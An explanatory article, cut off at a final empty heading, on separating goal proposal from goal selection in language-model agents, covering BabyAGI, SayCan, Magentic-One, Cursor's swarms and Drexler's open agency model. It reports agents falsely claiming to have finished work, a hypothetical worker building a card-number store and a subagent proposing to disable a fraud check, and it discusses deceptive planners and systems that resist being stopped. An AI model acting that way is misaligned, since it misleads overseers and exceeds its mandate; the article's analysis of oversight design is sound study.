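# Separating goal proposal from goal selection in language model agents

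## Proposing a goal, choosing it and carrying it out

Separating goal proposal from goal selection means building an AI agent so that some components suggest what to do next and a different component decides which suggestion to pursue. Companies have long divided decisions this way, with managers drafting a plan and a board approving it. Software developers now do something similar, because many AI agents consist of several language models, or copies of one model, that pass text to each other. Whether the division makes these agents safer depends on details that are often not clear from component names like "planner" and "supervisor".

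### Agents, scaffolds and subagents

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Their definition of an agent excludes systems without this loop, which answer one question and stop. The tools might be a web browser, a database or other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts delegating tasks to other agents among the ways an agent acts on its surroundings.

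The scaffold is the program around the model. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and passes messages between the parts. Definitions vary. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for whatever assembles the agent before the first message arrives, and "harness" for everything that runs afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code. This broad sense is more useful for questions about who decides what, because a rule that settles a decision can be anywhere in that code.

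A subagent is an agent that another agent calls to do part of a task. It can be the same kind of program as the agent that calls it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a coding agent in which the main agent and all the subagents are instances of one software class. An orchestrator, or supervisor, is a central agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to subagents, called workers, and combines their results. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor that sends calculations to a maths agent and look-ups to a search agent.

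### Five steps from a goal to a result

Take an online shop whose owner tells an agent to reduce failed payments. One planner suggests retrying declined cards automatically a few hours later, on the grounds that some payments fail only because a bank's system was briefly down. Another suggests rewriting the payment code, which is old and loses transactions. Meanwhile a subagent with the job of reading the payment logs reports that the fraud check blocks a good share of the failed payments, and it suggests switching the check off. This would certainly reduce failed payments. It would also let stolen cards through. A critic comments on the three suggestions, and one component, the arbiter, picks.

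It helps to distinguish five steps. Proposing puts forward a goal, subgoal or plan without committing the system to it, so the log-reading subagent is a proposer, like the two planners. Criticising attaches comments or scores to proposals without choosing between them. Choosing commits the system to one proposal. Carrying out is the work itself, and monitoring compares what happens with what the choice was supposed to achieve. Monitoring uses the trace, the full record of messages, tool calls and decisions in one run.

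This sequence is older than language models. In Soar, an AI architecture from the 1980s, one set of rules proposes and ranks candidate actions, the system picks the highest-ranked one, and another set of rules carries it out. Sumers, Yao and colleagues applied this pattern to language models in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). The economists Fama and Jensen had already described much the same steps in firms' decisions in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983).

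| Step | In the shop | Sumers and colleagues | Fama and Jensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Two planners and a subagent each suggest something | Proposal | Initiation |
| Criticise | The critic warns about stolen cards | Evaluation | (no separate step) |
| Choose | The arbiter picks, say, the retries | Selection | Ratification |
| Carry out | A worker writes and installs the retry rule | Execution | Implementation |
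| Monitor | A person or program tracks failed payments and fraud | Observation, which feeds the next cycle | Monitoring |

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They claim that organisations give the two to different people when those who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. In a small firm, where one or two people hold the relevant knowledge and passing it on is costly, the same people do both, and the firm guards against abuse by making them the owners. An AI agent has no obvious counterpart to that safeguard, because a planner cannot own a stake in the shop. The point about knowledge applies better to agents, because an arbiter separate from the planners has to get what it needs to know about the payment system from them or from another source.

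Many agents skip some of these steps. ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with actions, has no evaluation or selection stage, according to the analysis by Sumers and colleagues. The model generates one action and the scaffold executes it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that 7 of them rely mainly on this kind of loop. In such a loop, the model's proposal is also the decision, unless a person or a fixed rule intervenes.

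At the other end, *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that predicts a compound's mechanism of action from profiles of treated cells. Its developers call one component the arbiter. This component is a language model that gathers no evidence and may pick only from candidates that other agents have assembled. These candidates are its option set, the proposals available to an arbiter when it chooses. Fixed code then checks that the pick is a permitted label, has not been suppressed, has supporting evidence and faces no strong unresolved contradiction. If the pick fails, the system takes the best eligible candidate instead, and if no candidate has adequate support, it returns "novel".

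That last answer is a fallback, which is what a system does if the arbiter rejects every proposal. The options here are scientific answers rather than goals, but the same mechanism would work for the shop. Strictly, the arbiter is the component whose choice commits the system, and a component's label doesn't reliably identify it. In this case the fixed code can replace the model's pick, so the model and the code share that role. In other systems the arbiter may be a person or a panel.

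### Goals, subgoals and the parts of agency

A goal is a state of affairs that the system is meant to bring about, and a subgoal is one it adopts to reach another goal. In the shop, the owner has fixed the overall goal before any planner starts, so the planners compete only over subgoals, such as having a retry rule in place or having new payment code. This is the usual situation. For example, *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), which tests combinations of common scaffold components, defines planning as an instruction to break a task into sub-goals.

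The overall goal is less fixed than it looks, partly because a goal stated in one sentence leaves things out. "Reduce failed payments" does not mention fraud, so switching off the fraud check satisfies it as well as retrying payments does. Whoever picks the subgoal therefore also partly decides what the overall goal means.

Some agents also set tasks for themselves. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for agents that serve a user over long periods and look for work that needs doing. In the paper's example, an agent keeps failing to submit expense reports because the website has changed. A control component detects the pattern and creates a task to revise the submission procedure. The part of the system that does the work treats the task as complete after one successful submission. The control component then decides whether the new procedure replaces the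 old one, after a further test on the kinds of report that used to go through. The design therefore separates doing the work from accepting it, but the same component proposes the task and accepts the result.

Writing on AI safety offers a second way to divide agency, by the components an agent needs rather than the steps it takes in order. The four components are goals, which the agent acts to achieve; planning capacity, the ability to find actions that would further those goals; situational awareness, an understanding of the relevant circumstances; and implementation capacity, the ability to act on the world. People have all four together, but a built system can get each from a different source.

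Proposing falls mostly under planning capacity, which one can think of as a function that takes a goal and a description of the situation and returns a description of an action. Choosing has no component of its own. It involves comparing the plans with the goal, so the arbiter needs a statement of the goal and enough situational awareness to tell that the fraud check matters. The arbiter does not need access to the payment system, and it may not need to be very good at inventing plans. Eric Drexler's open agency model takes advantage of this by having AI systems write plans and leaving the choice to people.

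The ability to plan may come with unwanted biases or goals. A planner trained largely on programming tasks might favour rewriting code whatever the problem, which would be a mild bias. A planner with goals of its own would be more serious, and it is unclear how far developers can build strong general planners without giving them some goals of this kind.

### Four questions for any design

Because titles mislead, it is better to ask of any design what each component is able to do:

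1. Who can add an option?
2. Who can remove one?
3. Who can start work on one?
4. Who can stop it?

In the shop, the two planners and the log-reading subagent can add options, and only the arbiter can reject one or start work on it. That answers the first three questions, but the description so far doesn't cover the fourth, which a developer would have to settle. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, mentions pauses for human feedback and automatic stops such as a maximum number of iterations. An iteration limit would halt a runaway worker but would not turn a disabled fraud check back on.

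The answer to the third question depends on what counts as starting. In *LEAP* (2026), a method for speeding up agents, a draft model that skips the reasoning proposes several actions in a row and runs them at once, but only in a copy of the environment. The main model then works out its own action at each point. The system keeps the drafted actions up to the first mismatch and replaces that one with the main model's action, so it commits only to actions that the main model also produced. A planner in the shop could likewise test its retry rule without committing anyone to anything, as long as it used a copy of the payment database and didn't charge a real card.

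Suppose only one planner responds, and it offers only the rewrite. The arbiter can only approve the rewrite or accept the fallback, which is whatever happens after a rejection, so the fallback matters a great deal. If rejection means the shop carries on as before, an arbiter with doubts about the rewrite may still approve it, since the alternative is to leave the failures unfixed. If rejection sends the planner back for another attempt, as the scheme of Sumers and colleagues allows, the arbiter has more influence, though the planner still writes every option.

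When an orchestrator lists three plans and then picks one, the trace shows proposal and selection as separate steps, but the same model does both. Any blind spot that kept a good plan off the list will probably still be there when the model chooses. In the pattern that Anthropic describes, the orchestrator has this dual role over subtasks, since it determines what they are, delegates them and synthesises the results. Separating the two roles would require a second source of options, or someone else with the power to stop the work.

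An arbiter can go ahead with a proposal that an ordinary critic has scored low. A critic with a veto can remove proposals, so it holds part of the arbiter's power. The larger the share of proposals it can remove, the more of that power it holds. If it can strike out two of the shop's three proposals, the arbiter can only approve or reject the one that is left. The critic still doesn't have the arbiter's full role, because it cannot start work on the proposal it prefers.

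A worker that adds a task midway is harder to police. The arbiter has chosen the retries, and the worker installing them finds that a retry needs the customer's card number, which the shop does not keep. It starts building a store of card numbers. Nobody proposed this to the arbiter, so the worker has proposed, chosen and carried out this subgoal itself. Requiring the worker to take every new decision to the arbiter would be unworkable, because all work involves small decisions and an arbiter that rules on each file name is doing the job itself. A sensible rule might be to require it only when knowing about the addition could have changed the arbiter's choice, as it surely could with a store of card numbers. However, a scaffold can't apply that test mechanically, and the worker is badly placed to apply it to itself.

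The last case passes every formal check. The rewrite plan has twenty steps. Step fourteen switches off the fraud check during the changeover, and no step turns it on again. Strictly speaking, when the arbiter approves the plan, it commits the system to switching off the fraud check, a subgoal it might have refused if it had been proposed alone. If the arbiter received only a summary, step fourteen was never in its option set. Committing to smaller pieces helps. In *LEAP* the main model checks single actions, so it doesn't approve a step as part of a bundle. But it has to produce its own output for every action, and checking actions one at a time may miss where a series of them is heading.

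### Control and failure in one place

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its error alone is enough to make the whole system fail. NASA (2018) uses the term "single failure point" for an independent element of a system whose failure would mean losing the objectives, the hardware or the crew, and its definition explicitly covers software and people as well as hardware. A single point of control is a component through which every commitment must pass, so that it can stop any of them.

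An arbiter can easily be both a safeguard and a single point of failure. Suppose no work in the shop starts without its approval, and nothing downstream checks its decisions. It can then block any proposal to turn off the fraud check, no matter which proposer makes it or how often. But if it approves one by mistake, that alone is enough for the check to be turned off.

A component can also have one of these properties without the other. A worker with full access to the live payment database is a point of failure because it could ruin the shop with one bad command, but it doesn't control what the other components do. If the developer kept the arbiter and added fixed code that blocks any change to the fraud settings, every commitment would still pass through the arbiter, but its mistaken approval would no longer be enough to switch off the fraud check. Using a second language model instead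 of fixed code would give less assurance if it tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the arbiter.

This kind of backstop addresses only wrongful approval. An arbiter that can stop every commitment can also stop a necessary one by mistake. If it rejects the retries and every other proposal, the payments keep failing and the owner's objective is not met. A later check can't fix this, because no proposal reaches it. The developer could let proposals bypass the arbiter after a refusal, but then the arbiter could no longer stop every commitment. A good fallback, such as referring the decision to the owner, reduces the problem, but if the owner can overrule a refusal, the owner has the final say.

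## How agent systems assign the two roles

### Three early designs

The belief-desire-intention model is a design for software agents that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. It treats choosing what to do as a separate step. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the model as a loop. An option generator reads a queue of recent events and returns a list of things the agent could do. A deliberator selects some of these options and adds them to the agent's intentions, which are the options it has committed to. The agent then acts, takes in new events and drops any intention it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

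Intentions persist, so the agent does not reconsider everything on each pass. The paper's examples include OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Its sequencing agent chose a landing order and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time. It did not reconsider the order when the wind changed, as long as the aircraft could still meet their times. An aircraft can often reach the runway at a given time in several ways, for instance by flying low at full speed, but the programmers had given the agents for individual aircraft plans for only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so those agents could not choose any others.

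SayCan, a system that Google researchers built in 2022 for a robot in an office kitchen, also works from a fixed list, but it divides the choice between two models. A language model prompted about a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner whether or not the kitchen has one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by limiting the robot to a set of trained skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". At each step, the language model scores how likely each skill is to be a useful next step for the instruction. A separately trained value function scores how likely the robot is to complete that skill from its current position. Ordinary code multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product. Multiplying the scores assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

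Everyday Robots, the company that made the robot, gives the example of a drawer that contains a banana but no candy bar. Suppose that someone has asked for a snack and the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Skill | Useful next step | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the candy bar | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Pick up the banana | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

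The robot picks up the banana. It would have gone after the missing candy bar if the system had used only the language model, or to the table, the easiest option, if it had used only the value function. The system then adds the chosen skill to the language model's prompt and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

Human raters judged 84% of the agent's plans correct across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, compared with 67% when it chose using only the language model's score. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, at 64% versus 18%. On the longest tasks, most failures happened because the language model ended the task early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

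SayCan does not propose new options while the robot is running. Google's *Towards Helpful Robots* describes this as a safety benefit, since the language model can only score responses that the developers selected in advance. A score near zero from either model also works as a veto. But both scores measure whether a skill would work. In the shop, switching off the fraud check would score well on both, because it is easy to do and would certainly reduce failed payments.

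BabyAGI, a 105-line script that Yohei Nakajima released in spring 2023, has a language model write the candidate tasks. According to its README, the script takes the first task from a list and calls the model to carry it out. It makes a second call to create new tasks based on the result and a third to put the list in order, then repeats the process.

The division between proposer and arbiter is less clean than it looks. In the version that LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces, the prompt for the ordering call includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks," so the call is supposed to postpone tasks but never reject them. The code does not enforce this. It replaces the old list with whatever the model returns, so the model can drop tasks or add new ones.

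The objective in the guide's sample run is to write a weather report for San Francisco. After two tasks, the list had grown to nine, with publishing the report last, and the run reached its limit of three iterations without producing a report. Ordering tasks amounts to choosing between them only if the work stops before the list runs out, which happened here only because the user had set that limit.

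### Orchestrators that plan and choose

Later designs tend to put one agent in charge. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research team of five agents, in which an Orchestrator directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator works in two loops and keeps a written record, called a ledger, for each.

The outer loop keeps the task ledger. The Orchestrator fills this with facts from the request, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. It then reads a description of each team member and writes a step-by-step plan. In the inner loop, it answers five questions before every action, and the answers make up the progress ledger:

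- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent's instruction be?

If the Orchestrator reports repetition or a lack of progress, a counter goes up by one. Once the counter passes a threshold (two in the experiments), the system returns to the outer loop. There, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong and revises the plan, and all the agents clear their working memory. The process ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the system reaches a fixed limit on time or attempts.

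The Orchestrator adds options, removes them and starts work on them. The only power it shares is stopping work, which the counter and the fixed limits can also do, but the counter depends on the Orchestrator's own answers about whether the team is stuck. The Orchestrator has just one plan at a time, so it never has a set of options to choose from. Fourney and colleagues describe the plan as a hint that neither the Orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow exactly, so someone who read and approved it would still not know what the system was going to do.

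A task ledger makes this arrangement easier to inspect but does not separate the two roles. The ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, records each task's identifier, description, owner and status. Automated checks ensure that every pending task has an owner, and the fixed format makes it harder for an agent to use vague language to claim progress it has not made. A reader can see what the system is doing, but the ledger has no field for rejected alternatives.

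The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 works in much the same way. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a research plan and creates subagents, each with an objective and a description of its part of the search. The subagents choose their own searches, work in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to create more subagents or write the answer. A surprising finding in a subagent's report is in effect a proposal for a new line of inquiry. The lead agent decides whether to pursue it, as an arbiter would, but it also wrote the plan that the finding competes with.

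### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, generates many hypotheses before choosing between them. A scientist states a research goal. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate. Each result changes the hypotheses' Elo ratings, a measure originally used for chess players. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above its rival is expected to win about 76% of their comparisons, and beating a higher-rated rival earns more points than beating a lower-rated one. Another agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, and the ranking agent then compares the new versions with the others.

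The tournament decides where the system directs its computing effort, while the scientist makes the final choice of which experiment to run and can also add hypotheses. The two roles are therefore separate, but a scientist with time to read only the top five hypotheses is choosing from a set that the ranking agent selected. The agents also all run on Google's Gemini models, and separate roles don't guarantee independent judgement when the models are alike. The same problem arises in Anthropic's Project Vend, where one Claude agent managed another.

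### Cursor's redesigns

The makers of Cursor, a coding tool, changed their minds several times in under a year about how to assign these roles, and published their reasons. Wilson Lin began the work as a side project to have AI agents build a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of the task and repeatedly reported that it was done when it was far from finished.

Cursor's first version with many agents gave them all equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, with a lock to prevent two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a simpler check that rejected out-of-date changes, but Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026)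 that the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Each agent both proposed and selected its own tasks, and none could assign a hard task to another.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a fuller account published in February, describes a pipeline in which a planner set out the whole approach, an executor was responsible for completing it, workers did the tasks, and an independent judge decided at the end whether to run another cycle. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up each cycle, and agents that started in a bad direction could not correct course until the next one.

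Cursor then merged the planner into the executor. It also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The merged executor had nine jobs, including planning, reviewing code, merging changes and judging whether the work was finished. It went to sleep at random, refused to plan more than a few narrow tasks, did the workers' work itself and claimed to have finished when it had not. Lin plausibly attributes these failures to the executor having too many roles at once. But removing the judge may also have contributed to the premature claims of completion, and nobody tested the two changes separately.

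In the next design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and issues tasks but writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part and can divide it again. Each worker does its task in its own copy of the code and returns a report that includes any concerns and departures from the task. In Lin's January account, a judge still ends each cycle of this design, but in the February account, the judge was removed before subplanners were added.

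Cursor also removed an integrator agent, which checked quality across the whole project and merged everyone's changes. Work from hundreds of workers had to pass through it, so it became a bottleneck. After removing it, Cursor left the workers to handle conflicts themselves. Requiring every change to be fully correct also slowed the system, because one typo could halt everything while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin accepts a small, steady rate of errors in exchange for speed and recommends a clean-up pass before release.

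The swarm ran for about a week, peaked at roughly 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour and wrote more than a million lines of code. Willison (2026) built the browser on his own computer and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches. Observers had noticed earlier that the project's automated builds were failing. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said of the browser that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

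Cursor published another redesign in July 2026. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that planners now run on the strongest models and workers generally on cheaper ones. In the old swarm, planners unknowingly built the same thing twice in different ways. Planners must now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and ensure that no two branches of the work settle the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and a reconciler agent merges the documents when two planners contradict each other.

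Arbitration also returned in a more limited form. When two workers' changes conflicted, each worker tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon its own. Now a neutral agent resolves the conflict. Unlike the old integrator, which had to handle everything, this agent is called only when changes conflict, which may be why Lin doesn't report the same bottleneck.

Workers also gained some freedom. A worker that judges a change to core code worthwhile can make it outside its assigned task and leave a comment explaining why. Other parts of the program then fail to build, and the agents responsible for them find the comment and adapt. The worker thus proposes, chooses and starts the change before any planner has considered it.

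To compare the two swarms, Cursor had each rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual, without the source code or internet access. Cursor scored the results by the share of queries answered correctly in a test suite that the agents did not know about. After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%. With the model Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new one had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. It also settled on nine software packages, while the old one had 54, including three separate SQL packages.

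Runs of Cursor's agent swarm cost from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. In the cheapest run, the planners produced a small fraction of the text but accounted for about two thirds of the bill. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that a single Fable 5 agent cost $20,057, compared with $2,234 when Fable 5 planned for Composer 2.5 workers. Cursor graded the solo runs only informally, so this comparison covers only cost.

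These differences are large, but Cursor changed the version control, prompts, reviewing and conflict handling all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It also provides little evidence about separating proposal from selection, because Cursor separates planning from execution instead. In both swarms, the planner that proposes the tasks for its part of the project also commits the system to them.

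### Arbiters with less freedom

Other developers have given the central component less to decide. In the drug-mechanism system of *From Retrieval to Reasoning*, a language model, the arbiter, picks from recorded candidates, and fixed code checks its pick. Two other agents propose the candidates, one by interpreting images of treated cells and the other by considering the compound's chemical structure. They communicate only by updating a shared record of the evidence for and against each candidate. The chemistry agent can propose a mechanism that the images did not suggest, but if the arbiter picks it, the pick stands only with further validation, normally from the image evidence.

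A controller with fixed rules determines what evidence to gather next and when to stop, but plays no part in deciding which mechanism is correct. As a result, no component can both propose an answer and finalise it. However, a language model influenced the rules for the version that must recognise unknown mechanisms. It analysed failures on practice cases and proposed new rules for the controller and new guidance for the arbiter. The developers restricted these proposals to approved signals and actions, and froze the rules before the final test.

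This tight arrangement is possible partly because the answers are labels from a known list, with 26 mechanisms in some tests and 137 in another. The shop's owner has no list of every sensible way to reduce failed payments.

Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record for a system that runs coding agents, goes further and uses ordinary Python code instead of a language model as the orchestrator. The code assigns tasks, monitors agents and decides when to retry or give up. In an earlier project, a language model called PAPA had to keep the other agents supplied with work. PAPA "fell asleep regularly", the agents below it ran out of tasks, and better prompts did not fix the problem. The developers give no figure for how often this happened. Their other reasons for using code are that any language model in this role uses tokens to make scheduling decisions and that its wrong decisions are hard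 to reproduce, whereas a programmer can write a test for faulty code.

The developers acknowledge that the code cannot detect ambiguous tasks or results that show the original plan was wrong. In those cases, someone has to clarify the task or ask a language model for a new plan.

Like BabyAGI's ordering call, Bernstein's scheduler decides when a task runs, not whether it should run. The tasks come from a plan file written by a user or a language model, and users and agents can add more at any time. If a planner wrote a task to switch off the shop's fraud check, with clear criteria for completion, the scheduler would assign it as promptly as any other. Automatic checks afterwards confirm things like whether a file exists and the tests pass. A language model can also review the quality of the finished work, but this review is off by default. The user can read and correct the plan before the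 work starts, which is the only point in the design where someone is likely to ask whether a task is a good idea.

### How often the separation is real

The table applies the four questions to the six current designs for which the answers are clearest.

| Design | Who can add an option? | Who can remove one? | Who can start work on one? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, fixed limits |
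| Anthropic's research system | Lead agent; subagents through their reports | Lead agent | Lead agent | Lead agent |
| Cursor's July swarm | Planners; workers outside their task | Planners | Workers, mostly on planners' tasks | Cursor's staff; code that blocks changes to bloated files |
| AI co-scientist | Generating agents, scientist | Reviewing and ranking agents, scientist | Scientist, for experiments | Scientist |
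| Drug-mechanism system | Two evidence agents | Fixed code | Arbiter, subject to fixed code | Rule-based controller |
| Bernstein | User, planning model, other agents | User, by editing the plan; scheduler, after failures | Scheduler | Scheduler |

In the first three systems, the component in charge both proposes and chooses goals, so any separation between the roles is nominal. Each of Cursor's planners holds both roles, but only within its own part of the project. The other three systems separate the roles, although Bernstein's scheduler makes little real choice. Six well-documented systems are not a representative sample, but the even split is consistent with *Inside the Scaffold*, which found simple loops in about half of the coding agents it covered.

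The designs that separate the roles all write their options down as distinct items of the same type, such as hypotheses, mechanisms or tasks, before anything selects one. This makes it easy to have a different component do the selecting. An orchestrator that writes a single plan and revises it along the way never produces such a list, so a developer who wanted a separate arbiter would have to either make the orchestrator produce one or have someone approve the plan.

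*Magentic-UI* (2025), a later system with a similar orchestrator, lets the user refuse a plan. The user and the Orchestrator agree on a plan before work begins, and the user must also approve any new plan. The Orchestrator still writes the instructions for each step and judges whether the plan needs to change. If it fails to notice that the plan has gone wrong, nothing prompts it to consult the user.

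## The view that one arbiter gives people a point of control

Magentic-UI lets a user approve or reject an agent's plan. Some AI safety researchers want to organise far more capable AI around the same kind of human decision. They argue that people can safely use AI systems they neither fully understand nor fully trust, as long as those systems only make suggestions until a person picks one.

### The open agency model

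Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) gives the best-known version of this argument. Drexler starts from the usual picture of dangerous AI as what he calls a unitary agent, a single system that has its own goals, makes plans and acts on them. In this picture, people may be unable to read the agent's plans and may get only one chance to set its goals.

An open agency is more like a government agency or a company. People send a goal, perhaps with a budget and a rough sketch, to several generative models, which return a variety of plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help people select one. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, within limits on time and money, and monitors report the results so that people can revise the plan.

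In the shop, the owner would be the arbiter, picking one of the three suggestions and discarding the others. Drexler regards this as normal for generative models, since people already discard most of what those models produce.

Drexler's open agency model divides work into roles, but he stresses that an AI system of any ability could fill any or all of them, so he doesn't rely on weak components for safety. He says open agencies suit large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, while unitary agents can be efficient and unproblematic for tasks that involve quick decisions, such as driving or board games.

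The 2023 post is vague about who selects. Commenters disagreed about whether the selector would be a person or a model trained on people's preferences. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) specifies that people choose, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. A model can produce a plan without having a stake in whether anyone adopts it.
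2. Models write their plans where people and other models can read them.
3. The proposers and critics are diverse, so they are unlikely to share the same faults.
4. No component acts on a plan until someone selects it.

If all four hold, people can tolerate imperfect components, because a bad plan has to get past several critics and a person before it does any damage.

### Whether a planner has motives of its own

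People often make plans without having a personal stake in them. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in, and a good adviser sets personal preferences aside for a client. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives a reason to expect that AI could do this more reliably than people. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every intelligence people have known came with a drive to survive. But developers optimise models to perform tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the objective. Drexler accepts that a system with a persistent, unbounded goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but he denies that a system needs such a goal to be highly capable.

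In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2023), thinks the two are much harder to separate. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that reliably finishes them must keep returning to some target. Soares adds that this target may not be the one the developers trained for or the user asked for, and a person who tries to stop the system is then another obstacle to reaching it.

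One reply is that a planner may pursue whatever goal it gets. If it plans equally well for reducing failed payments and for reducing fraud, the owner can change its goal by changing the prompt. Any persistence would then come from the scaffold. A loop that prompts the model for a new plan after every setback keeps pursuing the goal even if the model has no preference. The loop still needs monitoring, but a developer can read its code and limit it, which is much harder to do with a preference inside a neural network.

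This reply fails if training has given the planner preferences of its own. When Drexler wrote his post, language models learned mostly by predicting text, and he already called agents based on them opaque and perhaps not the best starting point. Developers now also train models on long tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards the kind of persistence that Soares describes. It is therefore more plausible that a planner lacks its own preferences if it only answers a single request for a plan than if it has learned to carry projects to completion.

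### What separation adds to a written plan

The planner must write a plan in a form that other components can interpret, because they have to act on it. Drexler says people may be able to read it too, with caveats, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This gives the arbiter a useful rule. The shop's owner may not know enough about payment software to see why step fourteen of the rewrite is dangerous, but can refuse a plan that gives no reason for switching off the fraud check.

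A commenter on Drexler's post objects that the contrast with unitary agents is a straw man, because developers will probably build general AI from several components anyway. The commenter adds that a sensible developer would have even a unitary agent write out its plans, work within limits on time and budget, and get human approval before acting. If so, most of the advantages Drexler lists have little to do with separating the roles.

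*Magentic-One* supports this objection. Its Orchestrator both proposes and chooses, but it writes its plan down and works under fixed limits. Drexler has responded to a related complaint, that he ignores the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated", and that he wants people to consider a wider range of systems. His response is fair, but it doesn't show that an open agency is safer than a well-supervised unitary agent.

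The objection is right about readable plans and budgets but weaker on selection. A supervisor who receives one plan from one agent can approve or refuse it, but has to think of any alternatives alone. In an open agency, the supervisor also sees other planners' proposals and critics' reviews of each plan. The retry plan, for example, shows that the shop can reduce failed payments without touching the fraud check. This benefit depends on real alternatives, so three versions of the same plan from the same model would add little.

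The same comment argues that a readable plan may still be deceptive, and that developers should also examine what happens inside the model while it writes the plan. Separation doesn't remove the need for this. At best, a deceptive planner has to mislead critics as well as a person, but this doesn't establish how often people catch misleading proposals in practice.

### Good components and a bad whole

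Drexler expects critics with opposing jobs to expose each other's faults, and he argues that differences between them and limits on communication would make collusion difficult. How independent such critics are in practice is an empirical question. But even honest and independent components can form a system that behaves badly.

Another part of the discussion under Drexler's post gives human examples of this. A corporation made up of good people can be harmful, and individually reasonable users can exhaust a shared resource. Organisations can also be very hard to redirect, so the whole agency may not accept a new goal even if a planner is willing to accept a new prompt. A different comment raises the problem of competition for budgets. If the agency gives more resources to planners whose proposals win approval, it rewards whatever wins approval.

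Suppose the shop keeps the planners whose plans the owner approves most often. The owner tends to approve plans that predict a large drop in failed payments, so after a year the remaining planners are the ones that predict the largest drops. This can happen without any planner intending to deceive anyone, and a critic that reads one plan at a time may find nothing unusual.

One reader replied that models are under pressure not to deceive, because the logs preserve every deception and people will stop using a model they catch. This argument applies only to deceptions people detect, and it concerns individual models, whereas the objection was about the system. Comparing each plan's promised reduction with the actual one would help more, because the shop would stop using planners that exaggerate.

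*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues against this view from the record of human institutions. Nobody understands every part of a space programme, and no unified agent runs it, but spacecraft reach the Moon. Drexler also expects AI components to be easier to steer than people, who bring their own ambitions to work. The space programme example is less reassuring than he suggests, since NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after the process for deciding whether to launch failed to act on engineers' warnings.

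Imperfect components are therefore tolerable when their faults show up in a particular plan, where a critic or the arbiter can find them. The argument is weaker for faults that appear only across many decisions. It is also weaker for the arbiter than for the proposers and critics. Drexler writes that in a robust structure "no component is critical", which is hard to reconcile with an arbiter that every plan must pass through.

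### The cost of waiting for people

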